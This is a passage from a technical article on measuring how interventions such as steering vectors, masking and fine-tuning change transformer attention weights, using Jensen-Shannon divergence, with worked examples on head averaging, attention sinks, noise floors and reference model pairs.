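The two sides are equal only if, for each token, every head changes that token's weight by the same factor. The same argument applies to Gao and colleagues' formula, with $q_{hj}$ in place of $m_{hj}$.

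The mean of the per-head JSDs can exceed the JSD of the head-averaged attention by as much as ln 2, the maximum possible JSD. Suppose a layer has two heads and the text has two tokens. In the baseline run, head A puts all its weight on the first token and head B puts all its weight on the second. After the intervention they swap targets. Each head's JSD is ln 2, so the per-head mean is also ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The averaged row is (0.5, 0.5) in both runs, so the head-averaged JSD is 0. With more realistic weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the per-head mean is 0.637 and the head-averaged JSD is still 0.

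The swap would leave the layer's output unchanged if the two heads had identical OV circuits. But heads have separate value and output matrices, so they normally copy different information from the same token. The head-averaged row does not record which head attended to which token.

Averaging attention over heads before computing JSD also hides most of the change in less extreme cases. If 31 of a layer's 32 heads divide their weight equally between two tokens and don't change, while the other head moves all its weight from the first token to the second, the mean per-head JSD is 0.022 nats. The head-averaged JSD is 0.0005 nats, about 44 times smaller, because the averaged row changes only from (0.516, 0.484) to (0.484, 0.516).

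The order of averaging mattered in a study of image models that used entropy instead of JSD. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) adds two training losses to DINOv2, a model that processes images as sequences of patches, and measures how widely its heads spread their attention. The mean entropy of the individual heads was lower than in the original model, so on average each head concentrated on a smaller region. The entropy of the head-averaged attention was high because different heads covered different regions. That value alone would not show that individual heads had become more concentrated.

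### When only a few heads change

Computing the divergence before averaging prevents changes in different heads from cancelling out, but a mean over all heads still dilutes a change confined to a few of them. The table gives three hypothetical results for a model with 1,024 heads. Each head's value is an average over query positions and prompts.

| Heads that change | JSD of each | Mean over all heads | 99th percentile | Maximum |
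|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| 20 | 0.173 | 0.0034 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.0034 | 0 | 0.693 |

All three have the same mean. In the last, five heads attend to entirely different tokens after the intervention, but even the 99th percentile does not reflect this change, because about ten heads lie above it.

A useful attention signal can be confined to a very small share of heads, so five heads out of 1,024 is a realistic number. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) trains a probe, a simple classifier, to separate correct from incorrect answers using the KL divergence between each head's attention and a uniform distribution. The probe selected only about 0.5% of the heads. The divergence is computed from a single run, so the result does not show how many heads an intervention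 would change.

The paper presents its divergences as a heatmap with one cell for each head in each layer. For attention JSD, each cell is $J_{\ell h i n}$ averaged over query positions and prompts. Such a map distinguishes all three rows of the table and shows which heads are involved. A study without room for the map can report the mean along with upper quantiles and the maximum.

The meaning of the maximum depends on what it is taken over. The largest of 1,024 head averages is fairly stable, but the largest of 20 million single rows is likely to be high for almost any intervention, and it can rise but not fall as the researcher adds prompts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures output divergence, clearly reports the mean JSD between the two next-token distributions for each run and the maximum over token positions.

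Averages over layers have the same weakness. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, measure the share of attention that goes to the first token and report the worst layer alongside the average. In their example, a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average but 83% in one layer.

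Some models don't have attention rows in every layer. According to Rizwan and colleagues, only 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use softmax attention. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running state and doesn't produce weights that sum to 1. Attention JSD for such a model covers about a quarter of its layers, and a low value gives no information about the rest.

### Query positions, row length and padding

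In a model whose tokens cannot attend to later positions, the first token can attend only to itself. Its row is a single weight of 1 in both runs, so its JSD is always 0. Rizwan and colleagues skip this position because it would inflate their average weight on the first token. But including it lowers the average JSD, by 10% for a 10-token prompt and by 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt. BERT does not have this problem because its first token can attend to the whole text.

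Later rows have more entries. The maximum JSD is ln 2 for every row with at least two entries, but typical values can vary with row length. In Fan and Tan's masking experiments, as the texts grew longer, up to 1,024 tokens, the mean JSD rose from 0.291 to 0.345 nats for the fixed window, and from 0.069 to 0.086 nats when they kept the keys with the highest weights. Two studies that apply the same intervention to prompts of different lengths can therefore get different averages. Plotting the mean JSD against query position shows how much of the difference comes from length.

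Row length can also differ between layers at the same position. OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes models whose attention blocks alternate between a window of 128 tokens and the full text. At the 10,000th token, a row has at most 128 entries in half the layers and 10,000 in the others. Reporting a separate statistic for each set of layers avoids combining rows of such different lengths.

Software that processes several texts at once adds padding tokens to make them equally long. The mask gives padding tokens no weight in either run, so they contribute nothing to the JSD of a real token's row. But the software may also compute rows with padding tokens as the query. The researcher should discard these and average the JSD over only the rows of real tokens.

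### Attention sinks

The weights in a standard attention row must sum to 1, so a head with no useful token to attend to often puts most of its weight on an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the highest weight in 98% of heads.

In BERT, the sink is often the separator token that marks the end of a passage, rather than the first token. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that separators received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. In a head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. They suggested that heads attend to separators when their function doesn't apply, and that this attention does nothing. To test this, they measured how sensitive BERT's training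 loss was to each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, where attention to separators becomes high, the loss was barely sensitive to the weights on them.

A sink can dominate or compress the full-row JSD, as the previous section showed, which supports removing it before computing the JSD. *Surgery* (2026) notes that the sink can be at any position and its strength varies between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, it is strong in the first head of layer 32 and weak in the first head of layer 1. The researcher should therefore identify the sink from the baseline weights, instead of assuming it is the first token, and remove the same token from both rows.

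Removing the sink also discards information. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink's value vector as approximately zero. If the sink has weight $s$ and $p'_j$ are the rescaled weights on the other tokens, the weighted sum of values is then

$$\sum_j p_j v_j \;\approx\; (1-s)\sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} p'_j v_j$$

The factor $1-s$ scales the whole head's output. Suppose an intervention raises the sink weight $s$ from 0.5 to 0.95 and keeps the other weights in proportion. The head's output shrinks to a tenth, but the JSD computed without the sink is 0. The full-row JSD is 0.142 nats.

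A researcher can avoid choosing between the two by splitting the full-row JSD. If $s$ and $t$ are the sink's weights in the baseline and intervened runs, and $p'$ and $q'$ are the rescaled rows, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \mathrm{JSD}\big((s,1-s),(t,1-t)\big) + \tfrac{1-s}{2}D(p'\,\|\,m') + \tfrac{1-t}{2}D(q'\,\|\,m')$$

where $m' = \frac{(1-s)p' + (1-t)q'}{2-s-t}$ is the midpoint of the full rows after removing the sink and rescaling. The first term is the change in the gate. The other two terms together are the change in how the head divides its remaining attention. For a baseline row of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), with the sink first, and an intervened row of (0.70, 0.06, 0.24), the JSD is 0.0618 nats. The gate accounts for 0.0324 of this and the remaining attention for 0.0294.

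Removing the sink can also reverse the usual inequality, making the JSD between head-averaged distributions larger than the average of the per-head JSDs. For example, in a layer with two heads, the first attends only to the sink and token A, and the second only to the sink and token B. The intervention reduces the first head's weight on A from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises the second head's weight on B from 0.1 to 0.9. Removing the sink and rescaling each head separately gives a JSD of 0 for both. Averaging the heads first gives (0.9, 0.1) over A and B before the intervention and (0.1, 0.9) after it, with a JSD of 0.368 nats. The convexity result does not apply here because rescaling after averaging gives more influence to the head with less sink weight, which is the first head before the intervention and the second head after it.

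Some newer models have a built-in alternative to a sink token. In the gpt-oss models, OpenAI added a learned number to the denominator of each head's softmax, which lets a head attend to nothing. The weights on the tokens then sum to less than 1, so the row is not a distribution. The researcher can add the missing share as an extra entry, which preserves how much attention the head gives to tokens overall, or rescale the row to sum to 1, which discards that information. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the same design and found that several heads still gave the first token substantial attention, so a researcher may have to account for both sinks.

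### Keeping the tokens the same

Matching rows must cover the same tokens. If each run generates its own text, the rows no longer correspond once their tokens differ. The usual solution is teacher forcing, which feeds both runs the same fixed text, either the baseline model's answer or one that a person wrote. One pass per run is enough, because the mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier rows.

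A drawback of teacher forcing is that the attention rows can come from text that the steered model would not have written. This happens, for example, when a steering vector makes the model refuse a request but the fixed text is the baseline's helpful answer. A researcher can also feed the steered model's refusal to both runs and report the divergence for each text separately.

Wang and colleagues cut rows of different lengths to the same set of tokens, the prompt tokens before the last 32, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This makes rows at different query positions comparable but excludes all attention to the end of the prompt and to the generated text. It would not fully replace teacher forcing, because if two runs have generated different words, their queries differ even where their keys are the same.

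The same problem arises when the intervention adds text to the prompt. Gao and colleagues put instructions such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" before each sentence, kept only the attention among the sentence's own words, and rescaled the rows. They also tested a prefix of five random words, to separate the effect of an instruction from that of any added text. Rescaling hides attention that moves to the prefix. If a word gives 60% of its attention to the instruction and divides the rest among the sentence's words in the same proportions as before, the JSD is 0. Keeping the prefix, with zero weight in the original row, gives a JSD of 0.274 nats, by the same formula as for masked attention. Reporting the prefix's attention mass next to the rescaled JSD shows both how much attention moved to the prefix and how much the distribution over the sentence's words changed.

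Gao and colleagues also had to match the model's tokens to whole words, because they compared attention with human eye movements. Following Clark and colleagues, they summed the weights going to the parts of a split word and averaged the rows coming from its parts. The merged rows still sum to 1. Each operation can lower the JSD but never raise it, so values for words aren't directly comparable with values for tokens. Comparing one model before and after an intervention doesn't require this step, since both runs use the same tokens.

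### Comparisons within one run

Clark and colleagues used JSD to compare heads within the same model, BERT. Like many papers that apply JSD to attention, theirs does not compare a baseline run with an intervened run. For each pair of BERT's 144 heads, they summed the JSD between the two heads' rows over all the tokens in their data, then plotted the heads so that similar ones were close together. Heads in the same layer were often close. The distances are sums, so they grow with the amount of text. This doesn't matter for a plot of relative distances, but the values can't be read as averages.

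*RealFormer* (He, Ravula and colleagues, 2020) compares heads in neighbouring layers. In the RealFormer model, each head adds the attention scores of the same-numbered head in the layer below to its own before the softmax. Over 8,192 examples, the JSD between these pairs of heads was lower than in a standard BERT model, especially in the middle layers, which is likely given that the scores are added. Head numbering in a standard transformer is arbitrary, so same-numbered heads in neighbouring layers have no particular relation, and a high JSD between them is unsurprising. Comparing one model before and after an intervention avoids this problem, because each head is matched with itself.

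The name "Attention-JSD" also belongs to a method for generating text. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, build on DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by contrasting the next-token distribution from a model's final layer with one computed from an earlier layer. DoLa chooses the earlier layer by the JSD between the two next-token distributions. Attention-JSD chooses it by the JSD between attention rows, after averaging all the heads in each layer:

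$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in C} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\bar a^{L}_t, \bar a^{\ell}_t\big)$$

In this formula, $\bar a^{\ell}_t$ is the head-averaged row of layer $\ell$ at the current token $t$, $L$ is the final layer and $C$ is a set of candidate layers. Averaging removes the need to pair heads across layers, but two layers can have the same averaged row even if their individual heads attend to different tokens. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the method did better than DoLa on all three scores with LLaMA-13B and slightly worse on all three with LLaMA-7B. In both cases the JSD is between two layers of one unmodified model, so a high value means that the layers attend differently, not that anything has changed the model's attention.

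## How an intervention shifts attention weights

An intervention changes a row of attention weights only if it changes the differences between the scores that enter the softmax. Adding the same constant to every score in the row leaves the weights unchanged. The simplest intervention to analyze is adding a steering vector to the queries of one head, where a short formula gives the change in every score.

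### From a steering vector to a new row

Take one query position. Let $q$ be its query, $k_j$ the key of token $j$, $s_j$ the baseline score and $\alpha_j$ the baseline weight. The researcher adds a steering vector $r$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the query. The new score is

$$\frac{(q+\lambda r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} = s_j + \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

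and softmax turns the shifted scores into new weights:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j e^{\delta_j}}{\sum_m \alpha_m e^{\delta_m}}$$

If every score rises by the same amount $c$, the factor $e^c$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The row therefore changes only if the shift differs between keys. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, write this as a ratio between any two tokens $a$ and $b$:

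$$\frac{\alpha'_a}{\alpha'_b} = \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r\cdot(k_a-k_b)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

If two tokens have equal attention weights, raising their pre-softmax scores by 3 and 2 has the same effect as raising them by 1 and 0. Either change gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Raising both scores by 3 has no effect on the weights.

Adding the same vector $r$ to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, because for a given query it shifts every token's score by the same amount, $q\cdot r/\sqrt d$, and the softmax cancels this shift. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) uses this fact to show that the constant bias some models add to their keys is redundant. However, most current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If the researcher adds the vector before this rotation,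 it points in a different direction at each position, and the shifts no longer cancel. Torop and colleagues leave rotary embeddings out of their proof.

The shifts also do not cancel when the researcher changes only some of the keys. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the stored key and value of one target token, which changes the score of that token only. Editing stored keys can also damage the model's output. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steered only the values after arithmetic on both keys and values, at a strength of 1, reduced the coherence of the model's text to 27%.

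### How large the divergence is

For small shifts, the JSD between the baseline and new rows is about one eighth of the variance of the shift.

1. When $\delta_j$ is small, $e^{\delta_j} \approx 1+\delta_j$, so the new weight is $\alpha'_j \approx \alpha_j(1+\delta_j-\bar\delta)$, where $\bar\delta = \sum_m \alpha_m\delta_m$ is the average shift under the baseline weights.
2. Raj and Wiggins (2008), in *A non-negative expansion for small Jensen-Shannon Divergences*, write the JSD as a series in $\varepsilon_j = (\alpha'_j-\alpha_j)/(\alpha'_j+\alpha_j)$. Its leading term is $\tfrac12\sum_j m_j\varepsilon_j^2$, where $m_j$ is the midpoint weight.
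3. Here $\varepsilon_j \approx \tfrac12(\delta_j-\bar\delta)$ and $m_j\approx\alpha_j$, which gives

$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac18\sum_j \alpha_j(\delta_j-\bar\delta)^2 = \frac18\,\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(\delta)$$

Doubling the steering strength therefore quadruples the JSD, as long as the shifts stay small. *Robust Quantum Sensing with Multiparameter Decorrelation* (2024) gives the general reason: JSD has its minimum, zero, where the two distributions are equal, so the first nonzero term in its expansion around that point is quadratic.

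| Baseline row | Shifts | New row | One eighth of the variance | Exact JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.731, 0.269) | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (1, 0) | (0.996, 0.004) | 0.0012 | 0.0008 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0, 1) | (0.973, 0.027) | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (10, 0) | (1.000, 0.000) | 3.125 | 0.216 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0, 10) | (0.004, 0.996) | 0.124 | 0.651 |

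In each of the first three rows of the table, the two shifts differ by 1. In the head that divides its attention evenly, the approximation is close to the exact value. In the head that puts 99% of its weight on one token, the variance is 0.99 × 0.01, and the JSD is 14 to 38 times smaller than in the even head, depending on which token gains. A low JSD in a sharply focused head is therefore weak evidence that the intervention did not change its scores. Such heads are common, since attention sinks receive so much weight.

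The last two rows show where the approximation fails. With a gap of 10, it gives 3.125 nats for the evenly divided head, far above the JSD's maximum of 0.693, and it gives much too low a value for the focused head. The focused head now has the larger JSD because the shift has moved nearly all its attention to the other token. A focused head's attention can therefore barely change under weak steering and then change almost completely as the strength increases.

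The rule also covers methods that alter attention weights directly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying a token's weight by $m$ and rescaling the row is equivalent to adding $\ln m$ to the token's score. If an instruction has 20% of a head's attention and the researcher doubles the weight on each of its tokens, it has 33% after rescaling. The variance of the score change is 0.2 × 0.8 × (ln 2)², so the rule gives a JSD of 0.0096 nats, compared with the exact value of 0.0115.

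Raj and Wiggins found that computing JSD as a difference of entropies can give negative results when the two distributions are almost equal, because rounding errors exceed the true value. A slightly negative attention JSD computed this way is a sign of rounding error, and a positive value of the same size is no more trustworthy. Raj and Wiggins's series for JSD avoids this problem because it stays non-negative wherever the researcher cuts it off.

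### Tracing the change through the layers

In a standard transformer, each layer's attention block runs before its MLP, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The point where the researcher intervenes therefore determines the first layer where any attention row can change.

| What the researcher changes | Attention JSD in the same layer | Attention JSD in later layers |
|---|---|---|
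| Queries | Above 0 if the shift differs between keys | Usually above 0 |
| All keys, by one vector added after any rotation | 0 | 0 |
| Some keys | Usually above 0 | Usually above 0 |
| Values | Exactly 0 | Usually above 0 |
| MLP output | Exactly 0 | Usually above 0 |
| Residual stream before the attention block | Usually above 0 | Usually above 0 |

A change to the values can have a large effect without altering the attention weights of the head that uses them. Zeng and colleagues show this with V-Steer, a method for making models follow the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicts with it. After the model has processed the prompt, V-Steer multiplies the stored values of the system instruction by a factor above 1 and those of the user's instruction by a factor below 1, but only in heads where the user's instruction contributes more to the predicted token. Token $j$ then contributes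 $\alpha_j m_j v_j$ to the head's output, the same as if the factor $m_j$ had multiplied the weight $\alpha_j$. In one set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B, V-Steer raised the share of answers that obeyed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

In the lowest layer that V-Steer edits, attention JSD would be exactly 0. It can rise in later layers, because the edited heads change the residual stream from which those layers compute their queries. The attention rows of the prompt tokens stay the same in every layer, because the model computed them before the edit. Averaging JSD over the whole text would therefore dilute the change, so the average should include only tokens processed after the edit.

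If a vector added to the residual stream changes the query by $\Delta q$ and the keys by $\Delta k_j$, the score becomes

$$\frac{(q+\Delta q)\cdot(k_j+\Delta k_j)}{\sqrt d} = s_j + \frac{\Delta q\cdot k_j + q\cdot\Delta k_j + \Delta q\cdot\Delta k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

If $\Delta k_j$ is the same for every token, the last two terms cancel in the softmax and only $\Delta q\cdot k_j$ can change the row. Torop and colleagues use this to prove that adding one vector to the input of an attention block is equivalent to steering its queries and values at the same strength. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because rotary embeddings rotate $\Delta k_j$ by an amount that depends on the token's position, and the normalisation step before each attention block rescales the vector by a different amount at each token. From the next layer on, $\Delta k_j$ differs between tokens anyway, because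 each token has combined the vector with its own context.

Steering queries and values at the same strength may also limit how far attention can move. Torop and colleagues compared the highest usable strength for each kind of steering. For most behaviours, they set this limit where any stronger steering would make more than 3% of answers ungrammatical or incoherent. The limit for queries was 3 to 8 times the limit for values, while the limit for the shared input was about the same as for values. Under the variance rule, a vector 3 to 8 times as strong produces 9 to 64 times the JSD. Steering the shared input therefore probably damages the text through the values before it can move attention as far as query steering can.

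Cheng and colleagues found that the refusal steering they studied worked mainly through the OV circuit. Almost none of the most important connections led into queries or keys, and steering kept most of its effect when they froze the attention weights. They steered Gemma 2 2B at layer 15 of 26, so all activations before that layer are identical in the steered and unsteered runs. More than half the layers would therefore contribute zeros to an attention JSD averaged over the whole model.

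Changes can accumulate in the layers after the steered one. According to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, ordinary activation steering can amplify itself across layers and generation steps. Editing the cache once avoids repeating the intervention at every step. Accumulated changes do not necessarily make attention JSD rise steadily, because a later layer can cancel part of them.

The direction of the vector matters as well as its location. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) studies models that process both sound and text. Instead of JSD, it measures the share of attention on audio tokens, averaged over heads. A steering vector derived from instructions changed this share significantly, mostly in the later layers. A vector derived from audio left it nearly unchanged, as did adding a written instruction to attend to the sound. A nearly unchanged share does not show that the attention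 rows stayed the same, because weight can move between audio tokens without changing their total.

Whether an intervention acts mainly through keys or values can also depend on the model. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) separates the two contributions by combining stored keys from a steered run with stored values from an unsteered one, and vice versa. The steered keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the steered values accounted for most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo-2-32B. Stored keys affect later tokens only through their attention weights, so attention JSD would be more informative about this intervention in Llama than in Qwen.

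Fine-tuning changes the weights, but much of its effect resembles that of a steering vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared hidden states before and after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the change for each input pointed in nearly the same direction as the average change, with a mean cosine of 0.91. Training one constant vector per layer matched LoRA's accuracy (0.746 against 0.745). Gröger and colleagues note that a constant vector's effect varies between inputs, because later layers process it together with each input's own hidden state. It can therefore shift the attention scores differently in every text.

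### When steering moves attention off the tokens that matter

Luo and colleagues used query steering to investigate why steering often makes models worse at unrelated tasks. They steered LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking, wealth-seeking, truthfulness and a set of behaviours related to corrigibility (accepting human correction). They then tested its reasoning and its ability to follow instructions.

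One measure of attention change is $\Delta M_S$, the change in attention mass on the focus set $S$. The focus set is the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of a head's attention on ordinary tasks, and the remaining tokens are the tail set. In texts of about 250 tokens, the focus set usually had fewer than 30.

Applying a power-seeking vector to ordinary tasks at a strength of 4 reduced the focus set's share by at least 0.10 in 31% of cases, where a case is one head at one generation step. In 10% of cases the share fell by at least 0.25, which implies a JSD of at least 0.031 nats by the lower bound $\tfrac12T^2$. There is no implication in the other direction, as a row with two focus tokens and one tail token illustrates:

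| Row (focus, focus, tail) | Change in focus mass | JSD from baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | – | – |
| Weight moves between focus tokens: (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | 0 | 0.114 |
| Weight moves to the tail: (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | −0.2 | 0.030 |

Moving weight between the focus tokens produces a JSD almost four times as large as moving weight to the tail token. But if the head can get the information it needs from either focus token and the tail token is irrelevant, moving weight to the tail token may do more harm.

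The errors that Luo and colleagues found are consistent with a loss of attention to important tokens. In one maths problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip. The steered model replied that the price was not provided. At a steering strength of 5, it falsely claimed that information was missing in 11 of 100 problems, and the unsteered model never did.

An obvious remedy is to stop steering from changing attention at all. Substituting $\delta_j$ into the variance rule shows what this requires:

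$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{8d}\; r^\top \Sigma_\alpha\, r$$

where $\Sigma_\alpha$ is the covariance matrix of the keys under the baseline weights. The JSD is zero if $r$ is perpendicular to every direction in which the keys differ. Luo and colleagues approximated this condition by removing from $r$ the directions in which the keys vary most. Performance on the other tasks recovered, but most of the steering effect disappeared. Complete removal would have to eliminate the effect, since query steering has no other route. The informative result is how quickly it went: removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variance in the keys was enough to remove most of it.

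Their alternative, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), blocks only the movement from focus tokens to tail tokens.

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of maths, instructions, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, and identify each head's focus and tail tokens.
2. Compute the differences between focus keys and tail keys, and find the few directions that account for 90% of their total squared length.
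3. Find the 20% of heads where the steering vector is most strongly aligned with these differences, and remove those directions from the vector. The other heads keep the original vector.

The gap between a focus score and a tail score changes by $\lambda\, r\cdot(k_a-k_b)/\sqrt d$, so removing these directions leaves most gaps nearly unchanged. Attention can still move within the focus set or within the tail set.

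| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | Truthfulness | Maths (GSM8K) | Science (ARC) | Common sense (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| Plain query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 |

SKOP kept nearly all the steering effect and recovered most of the lost performance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 75.2% without steering, 22.5% with plain query steering and 66.6% with SKOP. The GSM8K scores come from only 100 problems, so the 44-point recovery is more certain than the remaining loss of about 9 points. Results on Gemma-9B-IT were similar, and the corresponding figures were 79.0%, 20.4% and 66.4%. In a test of finding a fact in a 16,000-token text, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with plain steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

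SKOP's protection does not seem limited to the tasks it was calibrated on. When the calibration examples were instructions alone, without the GSM8K problems in the mixed set, the model averaged 52.4 over four tests of general ability, compared with 55.5 for the mixed set, 26.6 for plain steering and 59.6 without steering. Calibrating on reading comprehension alone was less effective, at 42.7.

SKOP also reduced the attention change that Luo and colleagues set out to prevent. The focus set lost at least 0.10 in 10% of cases, down from 31%, and at least 0.25 in 1% of cases, down from 10%. They did not report JSD or any other measure of the total weight moved, so these figures don't show whether SKOP moved less attention or moved it between less harmful places.

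In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues split the steering vector in the 20% of heads that SKOP modifies into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, then applied each alone. The kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss on the other tasks. The removed part produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss, and it still did far more damage when scaled to the same length as the kept part. It also took at least 0.10 of the attention weight from the focus tokens in 33.4% of cases, compared with 11.8% for the kept part. Which tokens lose attention therefore seems to predict damage better than how much attention moves in total. Luo and colleagues suspect that the useful part of steering works mainly by redistributing weight among the focus tokens, a change that attention JSD would detect but their own measure would not.

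## Deciding whether a value is large

The same JSD can correspond to very different changes in attention. In a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens, a JSD of 0.05 nats means that about 0.30 of the weight has moved and the gap between the tokens' pre-softmax scores has changed by 1.4. If the head instead splits its attention 99% to 1%, the same JSD means that 0.17 of the weight has moved to the other token and the gap has changed by 3.1. An intervention that shifts this head's attention further towards the 99% token can't produce a JSD above 0.0035 nats, however strong it is.

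Attention sinks also lower the maximum possible divergence. If a sink keeps 90% of the weight in both runs, the maximum is 0.069 nats, so a divergence of 0.05 nats is nearly three quarters of it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that sinks received 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B, counting as sinks the first 64 positions of each 2,048-token window, newlines, and any token that took more than 5% of the whole window's attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that larger models, and models trained on longer texts, should have more sinks. A threshold that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

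A head's sink weight also doesn't show whether a change in that head matters. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads one at a time and found that ablating those with the most attention on the first token had little effect on exam questions. But *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that, at least in the layers it tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over its last 64 tokens did more damage than zeroing the head. A change with a high JSD can therefore be harmful even in a head that the model could do without.

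Text length and the method of averaging also affect the value, so the useful comparisons keep the model, texts and averaging the same.

### The numerical floor

Two runs of an unchanged model on the same text can produce slightly different attention weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders gives two different results in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. On a GPU, the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of texts processed at once, so changing only the batch size can change the attention scores and the sums inside the softmax.

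Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much changing the batch size affects activations, but did not measure attention weights. In bfloat16, it moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last prompt token by a median of 1.3% of their length. In float16, which keeps three more binary digits, the median was 0.17%. In 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all the prompt activations stayed exactly the same.

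The variance rule gives a JSD of roughly 0.001 nats for a head that spreads its attention if rounding changes the scores by about 0.1, as a 1% error in scores of 10 would. Float16 would have an eighth of this noise and a JSD about 64 times lower. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain an average JSD of 0.05 nats, but could plausibly explain one of 0.001. Averaging over more prompts does not remove this effect, because JSD is never negative and the errors cannot cancel.

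To measure the noise floor, the researcher runs the baseline twice and computes attention JSD between the two runs. With identical settings the result may be exactly zero, because deterministic software removes random variation when the batch size is fixed but not when it changes. The second run should therefore vary whatever differed between the baseline and intervened runs, other than the intervention itself. Khatri found that each batch size behaved like a new sample of rounding noise, with no systematic drift, so three or four batch sizes give several estimates of the floor. Both runs need the same fixed text, because when the models generated freely in bfloat16, changing the batch size left 25% of the texts with different tokens at the twentieth position.

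Layers before the intervention site provide a second check, since their attention JSD should be zero or no higher than the floor. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) reports the same check on hidden states and found no difference before the injection layer. In a model that masks later tokens, attention rows at positions before the first steered token should also stay the same in every layer. A higher value in either place suggests an error, such as mismatched tokens or a vector added at the wrong layer. If fine-tuning alters every layer, there are no unchanged layers to check.

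### A reference pair of models

A change can be far above the numerical floor and still be small. In 2023, Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, the divergence between two models that differ only slightly in training. They used Vicuna 13B v0 and v1.1, which shared the same training data and strategy but had minor differences in text separators and in how the loss was computed. Vicuna and Alpaca were both versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. All three models are long out of date, and the findings are now of historical interest.

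The texts were five English science articles of about 30 sentences each, and the models processed one sentence at a time. The measure was the head-averaged, symmetrised KL divergence described earlier, not a true JSD.

| Comparison | Result against the reference pair |
|---|---|
| 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna | Above it in all three families |
| LLaMA and Alpaca, 7B and 13B | Not above it |
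| LLaMA and Vicuna, 7B | Not above it |
| LLaMA and Vicuna, 13B | Above it |
| Plain sentences and sentences with an instruction in front | Above it for all three families, especially in early layers |

Gao and colleagues concluded that scale changes attention substantially and that instruction tuning has a limited effect. But it changed how the models responded to instructions. In the later layers, the divergence between plain and instructed sentences fell for LLaMA but rose for the instruction-tuned Alpaca and Vicuna. A control prefix of five random words did not produce this difference.

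The finding on scale is hard to interpret as a change in attention because the 7B and 13B models were trained separately, and no head in one corresponds to a particular head in the other. The models also had different numbers of layers, so the comparison was between quarters of each network. The finding on instruction tuning compares each model with its own starting point, which is closer to comparing a baseline run with an intervened run. But averaging the heads first may have hidden changes in opposite directions.

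An intervention can affect attention even when the divergence stays below the reference. Alpaca 13B stayed below it, but its attention resembled the eye movements of native English readers significantly less than LLaMA's did in 16 of 40 layers, and significantly more in 4. Whether a value counts as large also depends on which pair of models sets the reference. Gao and colleagues used the 13B Vicuna pair even for 7B comparisons, because the 7B pair had a higher and more variable divergence. Fewer changes might have counted as large with the 7B pair as the reference.

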